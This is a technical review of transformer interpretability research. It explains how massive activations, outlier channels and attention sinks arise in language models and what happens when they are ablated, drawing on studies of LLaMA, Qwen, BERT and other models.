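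*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also includes normalisation in the circuit. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations first appear in layer 7, which corresponds to block 14 in the larger Qwen3 models. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block makes the first token's vector much longer than the others, because more of that vector's magnitude is in channels with large learned normalisation weights. The feed-forward weights then produce most of the amplification.

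This agrees with the quadratic account, which folds the learned normalisation weights into g_i and u_i. If these weights triple the projection onto the trigger direction, the output grows ninefold because it is quadratic in that projection. But the claim that one layer is responsible needs a small correction, because Qwen2.5-7B has two injecting blocks in neighbouring layers.

### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

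The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 in every head, whatever its query and key. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map:

attention output = Σ_heads O V h = M h

V is a head's value matrix, and O is the matrix that maps the head's output back to the residual stream. M is the same for every text. At later tokens, the attention weights depend on the text, so no single matrix describes the block.

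A fixed map still gives different outputs for different tokens, so training must also shape it to move nearly all tokens towards the trigger direction. When Sun and colleagues tested the models' vocabularies, the map did this for more than 98% of tokens in every model. In LLaMA2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens failed to produce a massive activation. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training.

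Yona and colleagues found how LLaMA2's first attention block separates the first token from the rest. In its heads, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so tokens mostly attend to earlier tokens when they can. The first token has none, so it must attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. A single unit in the first layer's feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

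On this account, a long run of one repeated token should look like a first token. All the value vectors in the run are the same, so any weighted average of them equals that same vector, and the influence of the text before the run fades as the run grows. Yona and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B with runs of about 1,000 tokens. Zeroing the units behind the massive activation shrank the vectors of both the first token and the repeated ones. But repeating some words did not have this effect, and they found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in LLaMA2.

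In Mistral-7B, where massive activations appear depends on a token's identity as well as its position. Oh and colleagues found that without a beginning-of-sequence marker, the activations appeared at the first full stop rather than the first token. With the marker in front, they appeared at the marker instead. When the marker came after the first full stop, they appeared at both. The vocabulary test did not cover Mistral, only Llama and Qwen models.

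### How full stops and line breaks imitate it

Full stops and line breaks can reach the trigger direction even when they are not the first token. Sun and colleagues trace this to these tokens' starting vectors, which are nearly parallel to the vector of learned normalisation weights, so multiplying by those weights makes the tokens' vectors unusually long. In many early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. Its attention output is close to the fixed map M h, as it is for the first token, and the feed-forward block amplifies that output in the same way.

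This would make punctuation an exception to the pattern that Yona and colleagues found in LLaMA2's first layer, where tokens mostly attend to other tokens. It also doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation. If punctuation attends to itself regardless of the preceding text, every full stop should trigger the amplifier.

### Why the middle blocks leave it alone

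The amplifier explains how a massive activation starts, but not why dozens of later blocks don't correct it. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation it calls read-blindness, in which these blocks barely read the affected channels but still write to them.

They trained three Llama-style models and one Qwen-style model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, and measured how much weight each matrix gives each channel. For each channel, they used the layer that gives it the least weight when reading from the residual stream. In the 1.28B model, a typical massive-activation channel had about a third of the average squared weight in that layer's value matrix, and about 60% of the average in its gate and up-projections. The matrices that write to the residual stream gave these channels about as much weight as other channels.

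"Blindness" is too strong a word. After normalisation, a massive activation can be thousands of times larger than the other values at its token, so it still dominates there even when its squared weight is a third of the average. The paper also counts a channel as massive if it ever exceeds five times the median, while the usual threshold is 1,000 times, although the largest activations it measured did reach 280 to 3,920.

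Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested whether outliers require any particular matrix to be read-blind. They retrained the 1.28B model with a value matrix that could not ignore any direction. The largest activation fell only from 2,270 to 2,120, and the other matrices that read the stream remained read-blind. When they instead fixed the gate and up-projections at random values, the largest activation fell to 681. The amplifier account predicts this drop because those projections could no longer learn parallel rows, but the model also had fewer weights to train.

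Read-blindness in the feed-forward blocks distinguished the future massive-activation channels from other channels by step 2,300 of 20,000, while the amplifier's gain did so only by step 4,500. The finished amplifier therefore probably doesn't cause read-blindness, but this order doesn't show that read-blindness causes the amplifier.

The two groups agree that each massive-activation channel has high gain concentrated in one direction, but disagree about whether the channels share that direction. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same eigenvector for all these channels in LLaMA2-7B, while Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.53 between these channels' directions, compared with 0.46 for ordinary channels.

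The two results may be compatible, because the second is an average over all 16 layers and the amplifier operates in only a few. The average would also be 0.53 if the directions were identical in two layers and, in the other 14, no more alike than those of ordinary channels.

*Which the Eye Fears* claims that no later block subtracts the massive activation, but late blocks in the Llama and Qwen models above do subtract it. The paper reports that blocks tend to reinforce the sign already present, but it takes a median over layers, which would hide one or two cancelling blocks. Read-blindness may help explain why the activation persists through the middle layers, but it does not account for the cancellation in the late ones.

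### Models with little full attention

Hybrid models offer a useful test because they use full attention in only a few layers. The rest use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that the largest activations occur just before each full-attention layer. In ten models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, this held in at least 99.4% of cases.

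The researchers followed one channel at one token through a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid model. Layer 11 wrote the massive activation. In layer 12, which has full attention, the token became an attention sink, and the layer added an update of opposite sign that cancelled most of the activation. The same sequence occurs in LLaMA2-7B, but over about thirty layers instead of two.

Adding more full-attention layers lengthens the carrying stage. In the same family of 1.3B models, activations between two peaks averaged 18% of the smaller peak's height with one full-attention layer in twelve, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. With full attention in every layer, the peaks merge into the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. The researchers suggest that the cancelling comes later when full-attention layers are closer together, but they traced the complete sequence at a fixed channel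 only for a short-lived peak.

They also trained 340-million-parameter models with one full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth, and the peak moved with that layer. In these models, the position of the injecting layer therefore depends on where full attention will use the result, which supports the idea that massive activations serve attention. The next section covers how heads turn them into keys.

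These findings also count against a strong version of read-blindness, because a model can evidently learn to cancel a massive activation in the next layer.

### Other feed-forward designs

SwiGLU is an efficient amplifier, but massive activations don't depend on it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward designs and otherwise the same settings:

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
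|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU, two layers | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None, extra attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The GeLU design, used in older transformers, passes a single projection through a curved function and doesn't multiply two projections together as SwiGLU does. It still produces massive activations almost as large as SwiGLU's, also in a single step. The quadratic form therefore describes how SwiGLU models build massive activations, but other designs can build them without it.

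Linear and attention-only designs cannot produce outliers in one block. They build the values up over several layers and reach less than a fifth of the size seen in the SwiGLU model, but attention sinks are more common in them.

### Where outlier channels come from

Outlier channels need a separate explanation because they are large at most tokens, whereas the amplifier responds to only a few. Raman and colleagues looked for channels whose average was at least four standard deviations above the overall average and whose values varied little between tokens. In all the LLaMA and GPT-2 models they examined, such channels first became numerous at the normalisation before the first attention block.

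The learned weights were responsible, since rescaling each token to a standard size added no outlier channels by itself. If a channel is always near 0.3 and its learned weight is 20, the attention block receives about 6 at every token. If the channel varied around zero instead, the same weight would only widen the variation, so a learned weight produces an outlier channel only where the channel's average is already away from zero. Replacing the learned weights of the affected channels with the average weight or with zero reduced the number of outlier channels.

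Multiplying this input by the query and key matrices creates further outlier channels. About 1% of the rows in the query matrix produce an outlier channel in the queries where the input had none. These rows have ordinary averages and spreads, so inspecting the weights alone would not reveal them.

These results concern the vectors that blocks receive and compute, where Dettmers et al. also counted outlier channels. The results do not explain the outlier channels in the residual stream. He et al. found high kurtosis there even without learned normalisation weights, and Elhage et al. found outliers when all channels shared one normalisation weight. Learned normalisation weights can therefore enlarge an outlier channel on its way into a block, but other weights must produce the large values that remain in the stream.

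## What do high-gain attention heads do, and how do outlier channels feed them?

"High-gain head" is a nonstandard term for an attention head that puts most of its attention on one or a few tokens. Researchers usually write about sink heads, dormant heads or exploding attention scores. The most common high-gain heads are sink heads, which attend mainly to a token with a massive activation and therefore add little to the residual stream. Less often, a head's attention scores keep growing until they destabilise training.

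### Large scores without a large output

An attention head with large scores doesn't necessarily add a large vector to the residual stream. The vector it adds is a weighted average of value vectors, so its size also depends on their lengths. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that attends mainly to the first token therefore has large scores but adds only a small vector.

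Suppose that the sink scores 8 and 1,000 other tokens score 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the sink receives 2,981/3,981 of the attention, or 75%. With a score of 4, it would receive only about 5%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, only the attention on the other tokens contributes to the output:

| Score of the sink | Attention on the sink | Attention on the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
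| 4 | 5% | 95% |
| 8 | 75% | 25% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Raising the sink's score from 4 to 8 therefore cuts the head's output to about a quarter. But the head can still respond to a relevant token. If one of the 1,000 tokens matches the query and scores 10, it receives 85% of the attention and the sink receives 11%.

In longer texts, a sink needs a higher score to keep the same share of attention. Against 100,000 tokens that each score 0, a sink with a score of 8 receives only 3% of the attention, and it would need a score of about 12.6 to get back to 75%.

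### How a massive activation becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues trace the link to normalisation, which turns a token with massive activations into a sparse and nearly constant vector. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show how this works. Two sink tokens differ threefold in size, but RMSNorm (without its learned weights) makes them almost identical:

| | Larger channel | Smaller channel | A channel that holds 0.2 |
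|---|---|---|---|
| First sink token, before | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First sink token, after | 55 | 33 | 0.004 |
| Second sink token, before | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Second sink token, after | 55 | 33 | 0.01 |

Each head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, giving approximately 55a + 33b, where a and b are the matrix's columns for the two large channels. Those columns are fixed after training, so the sink's key is nearly the same in every text. Its value vector is nearly constant for the same reason, and so is the little that the sink adds to the output.

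Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of sink tokens converge in LLaMA2-7B, with their cosine similarity approaching 1 after the block that writes the massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that after only two layers of LLaMA3.1-8B, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction in every text, even without a beginning-of-sequence marker.

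Because the key is constant, training can change the head's query matrix so that most queries point towards it. Sun and colleagues plotted queries and keys for a sink head and found that the queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the other keys. In a head without a sink, the queries were about equally far from both. These plots used t-SNE, which can distort distances. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured the close alignment directly, in LLaMA3-8B.

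The size of the massive activation also keeps the target steady during training. Peng and colleagues show that a sideways update changes a vector's direction in inverse proportion to the vector's size. The same update turns a token with a root-mean-square size of 41 about 200 times less than one with a size of 0.2.

Zeroing the source of the massive activation can remove the attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* zeroed the first layer's output in a three-layer toy model, and the attention scores and the length of the value vector returned to ordinary levels in the next layer. But this also removed everything else the first layer computes, and larger models can form sinks without massive activations.

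### How outlier channels shift the scores

Outlier channels affect attention differently because they are large at most tokens. Suppose that one of them adds the same vector c to the key of every ordinary token. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score of token j for a query q becomes:

q · (k_j + c) = q · k_j + q · c

The added term q · c is the same for every ordinary token, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. At the sink token, however, normalisation shrinks the outlier channel along with the other ordinary values, so the sink's score lacks this term. An outlier channel can therefore raise or lower the scores of all the ordinary tokens relative to the sink's.

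It can also add a constant vector to every query. If the sink's key points in the direction of that vector, every query will give the sink a high score. This follows from the arithmetic, and a measurement in OLMo-7B is consistent with it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* ended the same short text with each of 128 random tokens in turn and recorded the scores in layer 24. The sink tokens' scores varied much less than those of the other tokens, although this doesn't identify outlier channels as the cause.

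A nearly constant sink score acts as a threshold. The head's output is small unless another token's score is close to the sink's or higher.

### Why larger heads have more sinks

The dimension of a head, which is the length of its query and key vectors, strongly affects whether it develops a sink. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 32 heads per layer and varied only the head dimension:

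| Head dimension | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

Smaller heads also reduce the model's total attention capacity, which could have affected the result. A second set of runs held the number of heads times their dimension at 4,096. The sink ratio still rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256, so head dimension affects the ratio independently of total capacity.

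Sun and colleagues argue that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys. A larger head may also matter because it allows higher attention scores. If the entries of queries and keys have a typical size of 1, the largest possible score is the square root of the head dimension, which is 2.8 for a dimension of 8 and 11.3 for 128. Against 63 other tokens that score 0, a token that scores 2.8 gets about 21% of the attention, and one that scores 11.3 gets over 99%. Training can raise these limits by making the queries and keys longer.

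### Switching a head down

The simplest explanation of sinks is that they let a head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) based this "no-op" account on BERT in *Quantizable Transformers*. In two late layers, over 97% of extreme values occurred at full stops, commas and the marker that separates sentences. One head put almost all its attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so its output was close to zero. On other inputs, it gave some attention to ordinary tokens and updated only part of the text.

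Bondarenko and colleagues chose this head because channel 180, which has the most outliers, is in the third group of 64 channels, and they matched that group to the third head. But each head in BERT reads all 768 channels through its own matrices, so the numbering doesn't connect the channel to the head. The attention pattern supports the no-op account, but the evidence linking that head to those outliers is weak.

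They also explain why the scores keep growing. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a head can always reduce its output a little more by raising the sink's score. In the 1,000-token example, a score of 12 leaves 0.6% of the attention on the other tokens, and a score of 16 leaves 0.01%.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* tested the account in a one-layer model trained on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities, which the feed-forward block learned. After any of three trigger characters, the next one was a copy of the character before the trigger, which the attention head learned to copy. The head attended to that character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

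In that task, the sink's high score and its short value vector reinforce each other. When the value vector is short, more attention on the sink reduces interference from irrelevant tokens, so training raises the sink's score. Anything in the value vector then affects many predictions, so training shrinks the vector. In a simplified version of the model, the researchers proved that the score grows as half the logarithm of training time if the value vector stays constant. The score would then rise by only about 2.3 between steps 1,000 and 100,000.

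The same study found that head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B behaves this way on real text. It attends to relevant tokens in computer code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the head's output made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions of Wikipedia text.

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sink doesn't need to carry information. They gave each head in a 60-million-parameter model an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token's sink rate fell from 18% to zero, and the loss hardly changed. When they replaced the zero vector with longer and longer vectors, attention moved back to the first token.

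Heads may still switch on and off with the subject, even though Gu and colleagues found almost the same sink rate in all 17 types of text they tested. The rate is a share of all heads, so it can stay constant while different heads are active on different texts.

A sink head isn't necessarily inactive. A head that just passes the 30% threshold for a sink still gives almost 70% of its attention to other tokens, so the 92% sink rate in LLaMA2-7B doesn't mean that 92% of its heads do nothing.

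*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival view in which the sink is a staging area that holds information for later use. A sink at the first token can't hold information from later text, because that token can attend only to itself. The view could still apply to sinks at full stops and other later tokens.

Evidence from other ways of reducing a head's output also supports the no-op account. Models with explicit gates in their attention blocks form far fewer sinks, as a later section describes. Peng and colleagues instead made sinks form earlier in training. Their models outperformed ordinary transformers and did about as well as gated ones, as expected if sinks and gates serve the same function.

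### Limiting how much tokens mix

The no-op account explains how a head can reduce its output, but not why so many heads do this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention mixes an average over other tokens into each token's vector. If this happens too strongly in too many layers, the vectors become so alike that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

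They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the results for all the paths. If a sink takes 75% of the attention at each step, the other tokens share 25%, so a path with three attention steps can carry at most 1.6% of the change. More layers and longer texts create more paths, so the account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

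Three results support it:

- In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker, which serves as the sink.
- In the Llama 3.1 models, they counted heads that gave the marker more than 80% of their attention. The share was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.
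- In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became more common as the texts got longer. All the models had similar losses.

The Gemma test is hard to interpret because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The change might spread further in such a model simply because the model no longer works properly.

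Peng and colleagues' results also show that the loss without the marker is poor evidence of what sinks do. In LLaMA3.1-8B, removing the marker lowered the sink rate only from 94% to 89%, but the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. In Mistral-7B, the first token's sink rate fell from 87% to 2%, yet the loss improved from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral's sinks may have moved rather than disappeared, since Oh and colleagues found that its massive activations shift to the first full stop when the marker is missing.

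The effect of model size is also less consistent than the Llama 3.1 results suggest. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks clearly increased with size only in Pythia. However, they used a threshold of 30%, and many of the rates were already too high to rise much.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and other tokens. This fits the mechanism above, because a massive activation overwhelms the sink token's own content before other tokens can receive it.

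After suppressing the massive activations, the researchers could restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. Massive activations are therefore only one way to produce a sink, which may depend more on having a value vector that adds little to the head's output.

The no-op and over-mixing accounts are compatible, since a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens, but their predictions differ. If sinks only switch off irrelevant heads, their number should depend on the text and the task. If they also prevent over-mixing, their number should rise with depth and text length even when the task stays the same.

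### Favouring nearby tokens

Sun and colleagues propose instead that sinks help heads concentrate on short-range patterns. In the sink heads they examined, most of the attention that didn't go to the sink went to tokens near the query. On this account, the sink absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant and mostly irrelevant tokens.

They tested this by training models in which only certain positions in the text counted towards the loss:

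| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Attention sinks became much rarer when the early positions didn't count toward the training loss. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks arise mainly from learning to predict with short contexts.

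The conclusion doesn't follow directly from the result. Predicting the 3,000th token also depends heavily on the words just before it, so a mechanism that favours nearby tokens should still be useful there. The measurement may also have missed sinks that formed further into the text, because it used texts of 64 tokens and looked only in the first half. Those positions never counted in the last two runs. The activations in those runs were also larger than in the baseline, by a factor of ten in one case, so the models had not lost their massive activations.

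The table also conflicts with Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training texts produce more sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter models, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 hardly changed the sink ratio. The small models trained on only 5 billion tokens, and their sinks developed faster when the texts were longer. Text length might therefore affect how quickly sinks form rather than how many eventually form.

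The no-op account has the strongest support of the three, because researchers have tested it by zeroing individual heads and by replacing the sink with an empty slot. Over-mixing and short-range attention may explain why a model benefits from quiet heads, but the experiments behind them are open to other explanations.

### Scores that grow without limit

Attention sinks are normal in models that train well, and their scores need to grow only slowly. In an unstable run, scores can rise into the hundreds or thousands, as they did in Moonshot's test with Muon. Hajra (2026), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, attributes much of this growth to heads that have to attend to many nearby tokens in a long text.

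The argument concerns the rank of a matrix, the number of linearly independent rows it has. For a text of n tokens, a head's scores form an n × n matrix. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key of length d, so the matrix's rank can't exceed d. If every token attends to the 50 tokens before it, the rank of the resulting attention pattern grows with n. Softmax can still approximate such a pattern from low-rank scores, but Hajra argues that the scores must get larger as the text gets longer.

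Hajra first tested this with a single head that had to reproduce a fixed pattern of attention to about half of the previous 50 tokens. At the same accuracy, the largest score rose rapidly as the text grew from 100 to 2,500 tokens, and increasing the head dimension from 25 to 50 reduced it substantially. A head restricted to the previous 50 tokens had much smaller scores.

A version of GPT-2 trained on books behaved similarly. With a head dimension of 64, training in bf16 was stable on texts of 512 tokens but failed at about 2,000 and 8,000. At 2,000 tokens, training was unstable with head dimensions of 64 and 128 but stable with 256 and 384. Replacing some heads with ones that attend only to nearby tokens also reduced the growth.

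Heads with a larger dimension therefore have more sinks but less runaway growth. A head can have large scores without a sink, since the heads in Hajra's account spread their attention over dozens of nearby tokens.

Numerical precision affects whether large scores cause a failure. The same GPT-2 runs that failed in bf16 were stable with 32-bit numbers. Between 512 and 1,024, bf16 can represent only multiples of 4, so rounding a score in that range could shift it by up to 2 and change its exponential by a factor of up to about 7.

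### Normalising queries and keys

The usual remedy is query-key normalisation, which limits the scores directly. Without it, and leaving out the constant scaling factor, the score of token j for token i is:

q_i · k_j = ‖q_i‖ ‖k_j‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the query and the key. The cosine can't exceed 1, so only longer queries and keys can make the scores grow without limit. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) describes how growth in either length can increase the other. The gradient on a query is a weighted sum of keys, and the gradient on a key is a weighted sum of queries, so longer vectors on either side produce larger updates to the other.

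Query-key normalisation rescales both vectors to length 1 before taking their product. In one version, each head then multiplies the result by a learned number C:

score = C cos θ

The score now lies between −C and C, however large the original vectors were. Another version uses a learned weight for each entry of the queries and keys.

Normalisation stops individual tokens from using the length of their queries to control how sharply they attend, because the whole head shares a single C. Without normalisation, if two tokens score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one receives 88% of the attention. Doubling the length of the query changes the scores to 4 and 0, and the share rises to 98%.

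Govindarajan and colleagues therefore normalise only the keys, which breaks the feedback loop but still lets each token control how sharply it attends. In a small image classifier, this raised accuracy to 73.4%, from 72.6% with standard attention. Versions that normalised both queries and keys scored between 71.6% and 72.5%. The differences are small, and results on images may not carry over to large language models.

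Normalising queries and keys doesn't necessarily remove sinks, because a sink depends mainly on the direction of its key. When Sun and colleagues trained their variant with normalised queries and keys, sinks remained almost as common as in the standard design.

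## What happens when outliers are removed from a trained model?

Removing outliers, a type of test called ablation, ruins the performance of many trained models but barely affects others. If a model fails without an outlier, it depends on that outlier, but the outlier doesn't necessarily store information about the text. For example, setting four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero destroys the model's performance, while fixing them at their average values does almost no harm.

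### Two channels in BERT

Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm that has a learned weight and bias for every channel. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a channel by setting both to zero in all 12 layers. Disabling outlier channels 308 and 381 this way changed 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters.

Researchers fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of one task, and then disabled the outlier channels. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. Disabling random pairs of other channels made almost no difference.

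Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test on five fine-tuned copies of BERT:

| Channels disabled | Average MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| Two random channels | 84.5% |
| 308 | 81.4% |
| 381 | 73.2% |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4% |

The two channels matter for different tasks. In the original experiments, disabling channel 308 lowered the score on a sentence similarity test by 23.4 points and the score on a grammar test by only 2.2. Disabling channel 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively.

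The damage also depends on disabling the same channel in every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest LayerNorm biases and their corresponding weights, wherever they occurred, BERT's loss rose from 2.30 to 3.42, compared with 4.53 when they disabled the same number of parameters in the two outlier channels.

Puccetti and colleagues count a channel as an outlier only if disabling it causes an unusually large drop in performance on MNLI, so these results don't show that every large channel is important. In an image model, they chose two channels by size and position alone and disabled them. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 classes, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a task with ten.

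### Outlier channels in larger models

Dettmers and colleagues ran a similar test on models with up to 13 billion parameters, zeroing at most seven outlier channels in the vectors that enter the attention projections. They measured the effect on attention separately for each layer, so that damage in one layer couldn't affect the next, but let the changes carry through the model when measuring perplexity.

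| Channels set to zero | Average largest attention weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All outlier channels | Falls from about 40% to about 20% | Rises by 600–1,000% |
| Seven random channels | Falls by 0.02–0.3% | Rises by 0.1% |

Attention therefore becomes much less concentrated without the outlier channels. But the control matches only the number of channels removed, not how much of each vector is removed. Suppose that seven of 4,096 channels each have a value of 20 and the others each have a value of 1. The seven then account for 41% of the vector's squared length, while seven ordinary channels account for only 0.1%. Removing random channels would therefore do less damage even if outlier channels had no special function.

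### Zero against the mean

In the most informative experiment, Sun and colleagues changed the same activations in two ways. They ran LLaMA2-7B normally up to layer 2, where its four massive activations first appear, then changed only those values and let the later layers continue.

| Four massive activations | Perplexity on web text (C4) | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.85 | 68.95% |
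| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 7.86 | 68.94% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so the model had no measurable ability left without its massive activations. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Likewise, in LLaMA2-13B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on C4 from 7.22 to 5,526, while setting them to their means left it at 7.22.

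The means came from 100 other texts, so they carry no information about the text the model is reading. The model needs a large value in these places, but the exact value carries almost no information about the input. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to bias terms, the constants that a network adds whatever its input.

This conclusion covers the size of a massive activation but not its location. The researchers replaced values only at tokens that already had massive activations, so the model could still use their location, such as a particular full stop. Normalisation also limits how much information the size could carry, because it removes most differences in scale.

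### Why a collapse doesn't reveal content

Zero is far outside the usual range of a massive activation. For the largest one, zero is 18 standard deviations from the average in LLaMA2-7B and 88 in LLaMA2-13B. For the median activation in the 7B model, it is less than one standard deviation away. Unlike zeroing ordinary activations, zeroing massive ones therefore puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

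Based on the earlier sections, the damage may spread through both normalisation and attention. If the other channels at the first token hold 0.2, removing the outliers of 2,622 and 1,547 cuts RMSNorm's divisor from about 48 to 0.2, so the next block receives the other channels at about 240 times their usual strength. The token also loses the constant key that made it an attention sink, so heads that normally add little may start to mix in irrelevant tokens.

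A constant can be essential without storing anything about the input. For example, if a formula predicts y = 100 + 2x, deleting the 100 makes every prediction 100 too low, even though the 100 contains no information about x.

The same caution applies to outlier channels, which Nrusimha and colleagues found to have averages far from zero. Zeroing such a channel removes both its constant part and any information in its variation between tokens. The BERT and Dettmers experiments did not separate the effects of these two removals.

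Without its outlier channels, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often. This might mean the channels carry information about word frequency, but a damaged model might also predict common words more often for other reasons. Disabling random channels doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it barely damages the model. A better control would damage BERT equally in some other way.

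Fine-tuning can make up for most of the loss. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both channels before fine-tuning rather than after, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points across the tasks. The tasks therefore don't need anything that only those two channels can provide. This is weaker evidence about what the channels originally held, since even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

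A general collapse in prediction after removing an outlier does not show whether the outlier stored memorised text. If it did, removing it should harm recall of that text more than prediction of new text, but a model that can no longer predict anything will fail at both.

### Models that hardly need their massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested only two models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran the same test on many more and found that the damage varies enormously. The table shows a selection of their results, with perplexity on Wikipedia text:

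| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The finite result for LLaMA2-7B suggests that the infinite perplexity in the earlier study was a numerical overflow, although a model with either result is useless.

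Setting the outlier activations to their means was harmless in most models, but it raised Gemma-3-4B's perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 when the input had no beginning-of-sequence marker. The activations may therefore depend slightly more on the input in that model.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Gated feed-forward blocks such as SwiGLU don't explain it, because Phi-4 has them and barely changes, while Falcon-7B lacks them and gets ten times worse. Models tend to degrade most if their massive activations appear abruptly, stay constant across layers and then vanish abruptly, as in LLaMA2-7B, but this pattern is weak.

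That pattern could come from the test, which zeroes the activations only where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, one early block writes the massive activations and no later block replaces them. In Falcon-2-11B, they grow in several steps through the middle layers, so later blocks may restore much of what the researchers removed. Zeroing the same channels after every layer would show whether such models work without massive activations.

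In Gemma-2-9B, removing the massive activations does much less damage than removing the token where they occur. The model has massive activations only when the text begins with the start-of-text marker. Zeroing them raises perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, while leaving out the marker raises it to 123. The model therefore either uses something else at that token or rebuilds the activations after they are zeroed.

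### Removing one weight

Removing a super weight prevents a massive activation from forming. Yu and colleagues report that this can raise perplexity a thousandfold. As a control, they zeroed thousands of other very large weights. This was a stricter test than zeroing random weights because, according to Apple, some of the weights they chose were larger than the super weight.

In a test on Llama-7B, removing the super weight lowered accuracy by 35 points, and restoring the massive activation recovered only about 15 of them. The super weight also contributes to its channel at all other tokens, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

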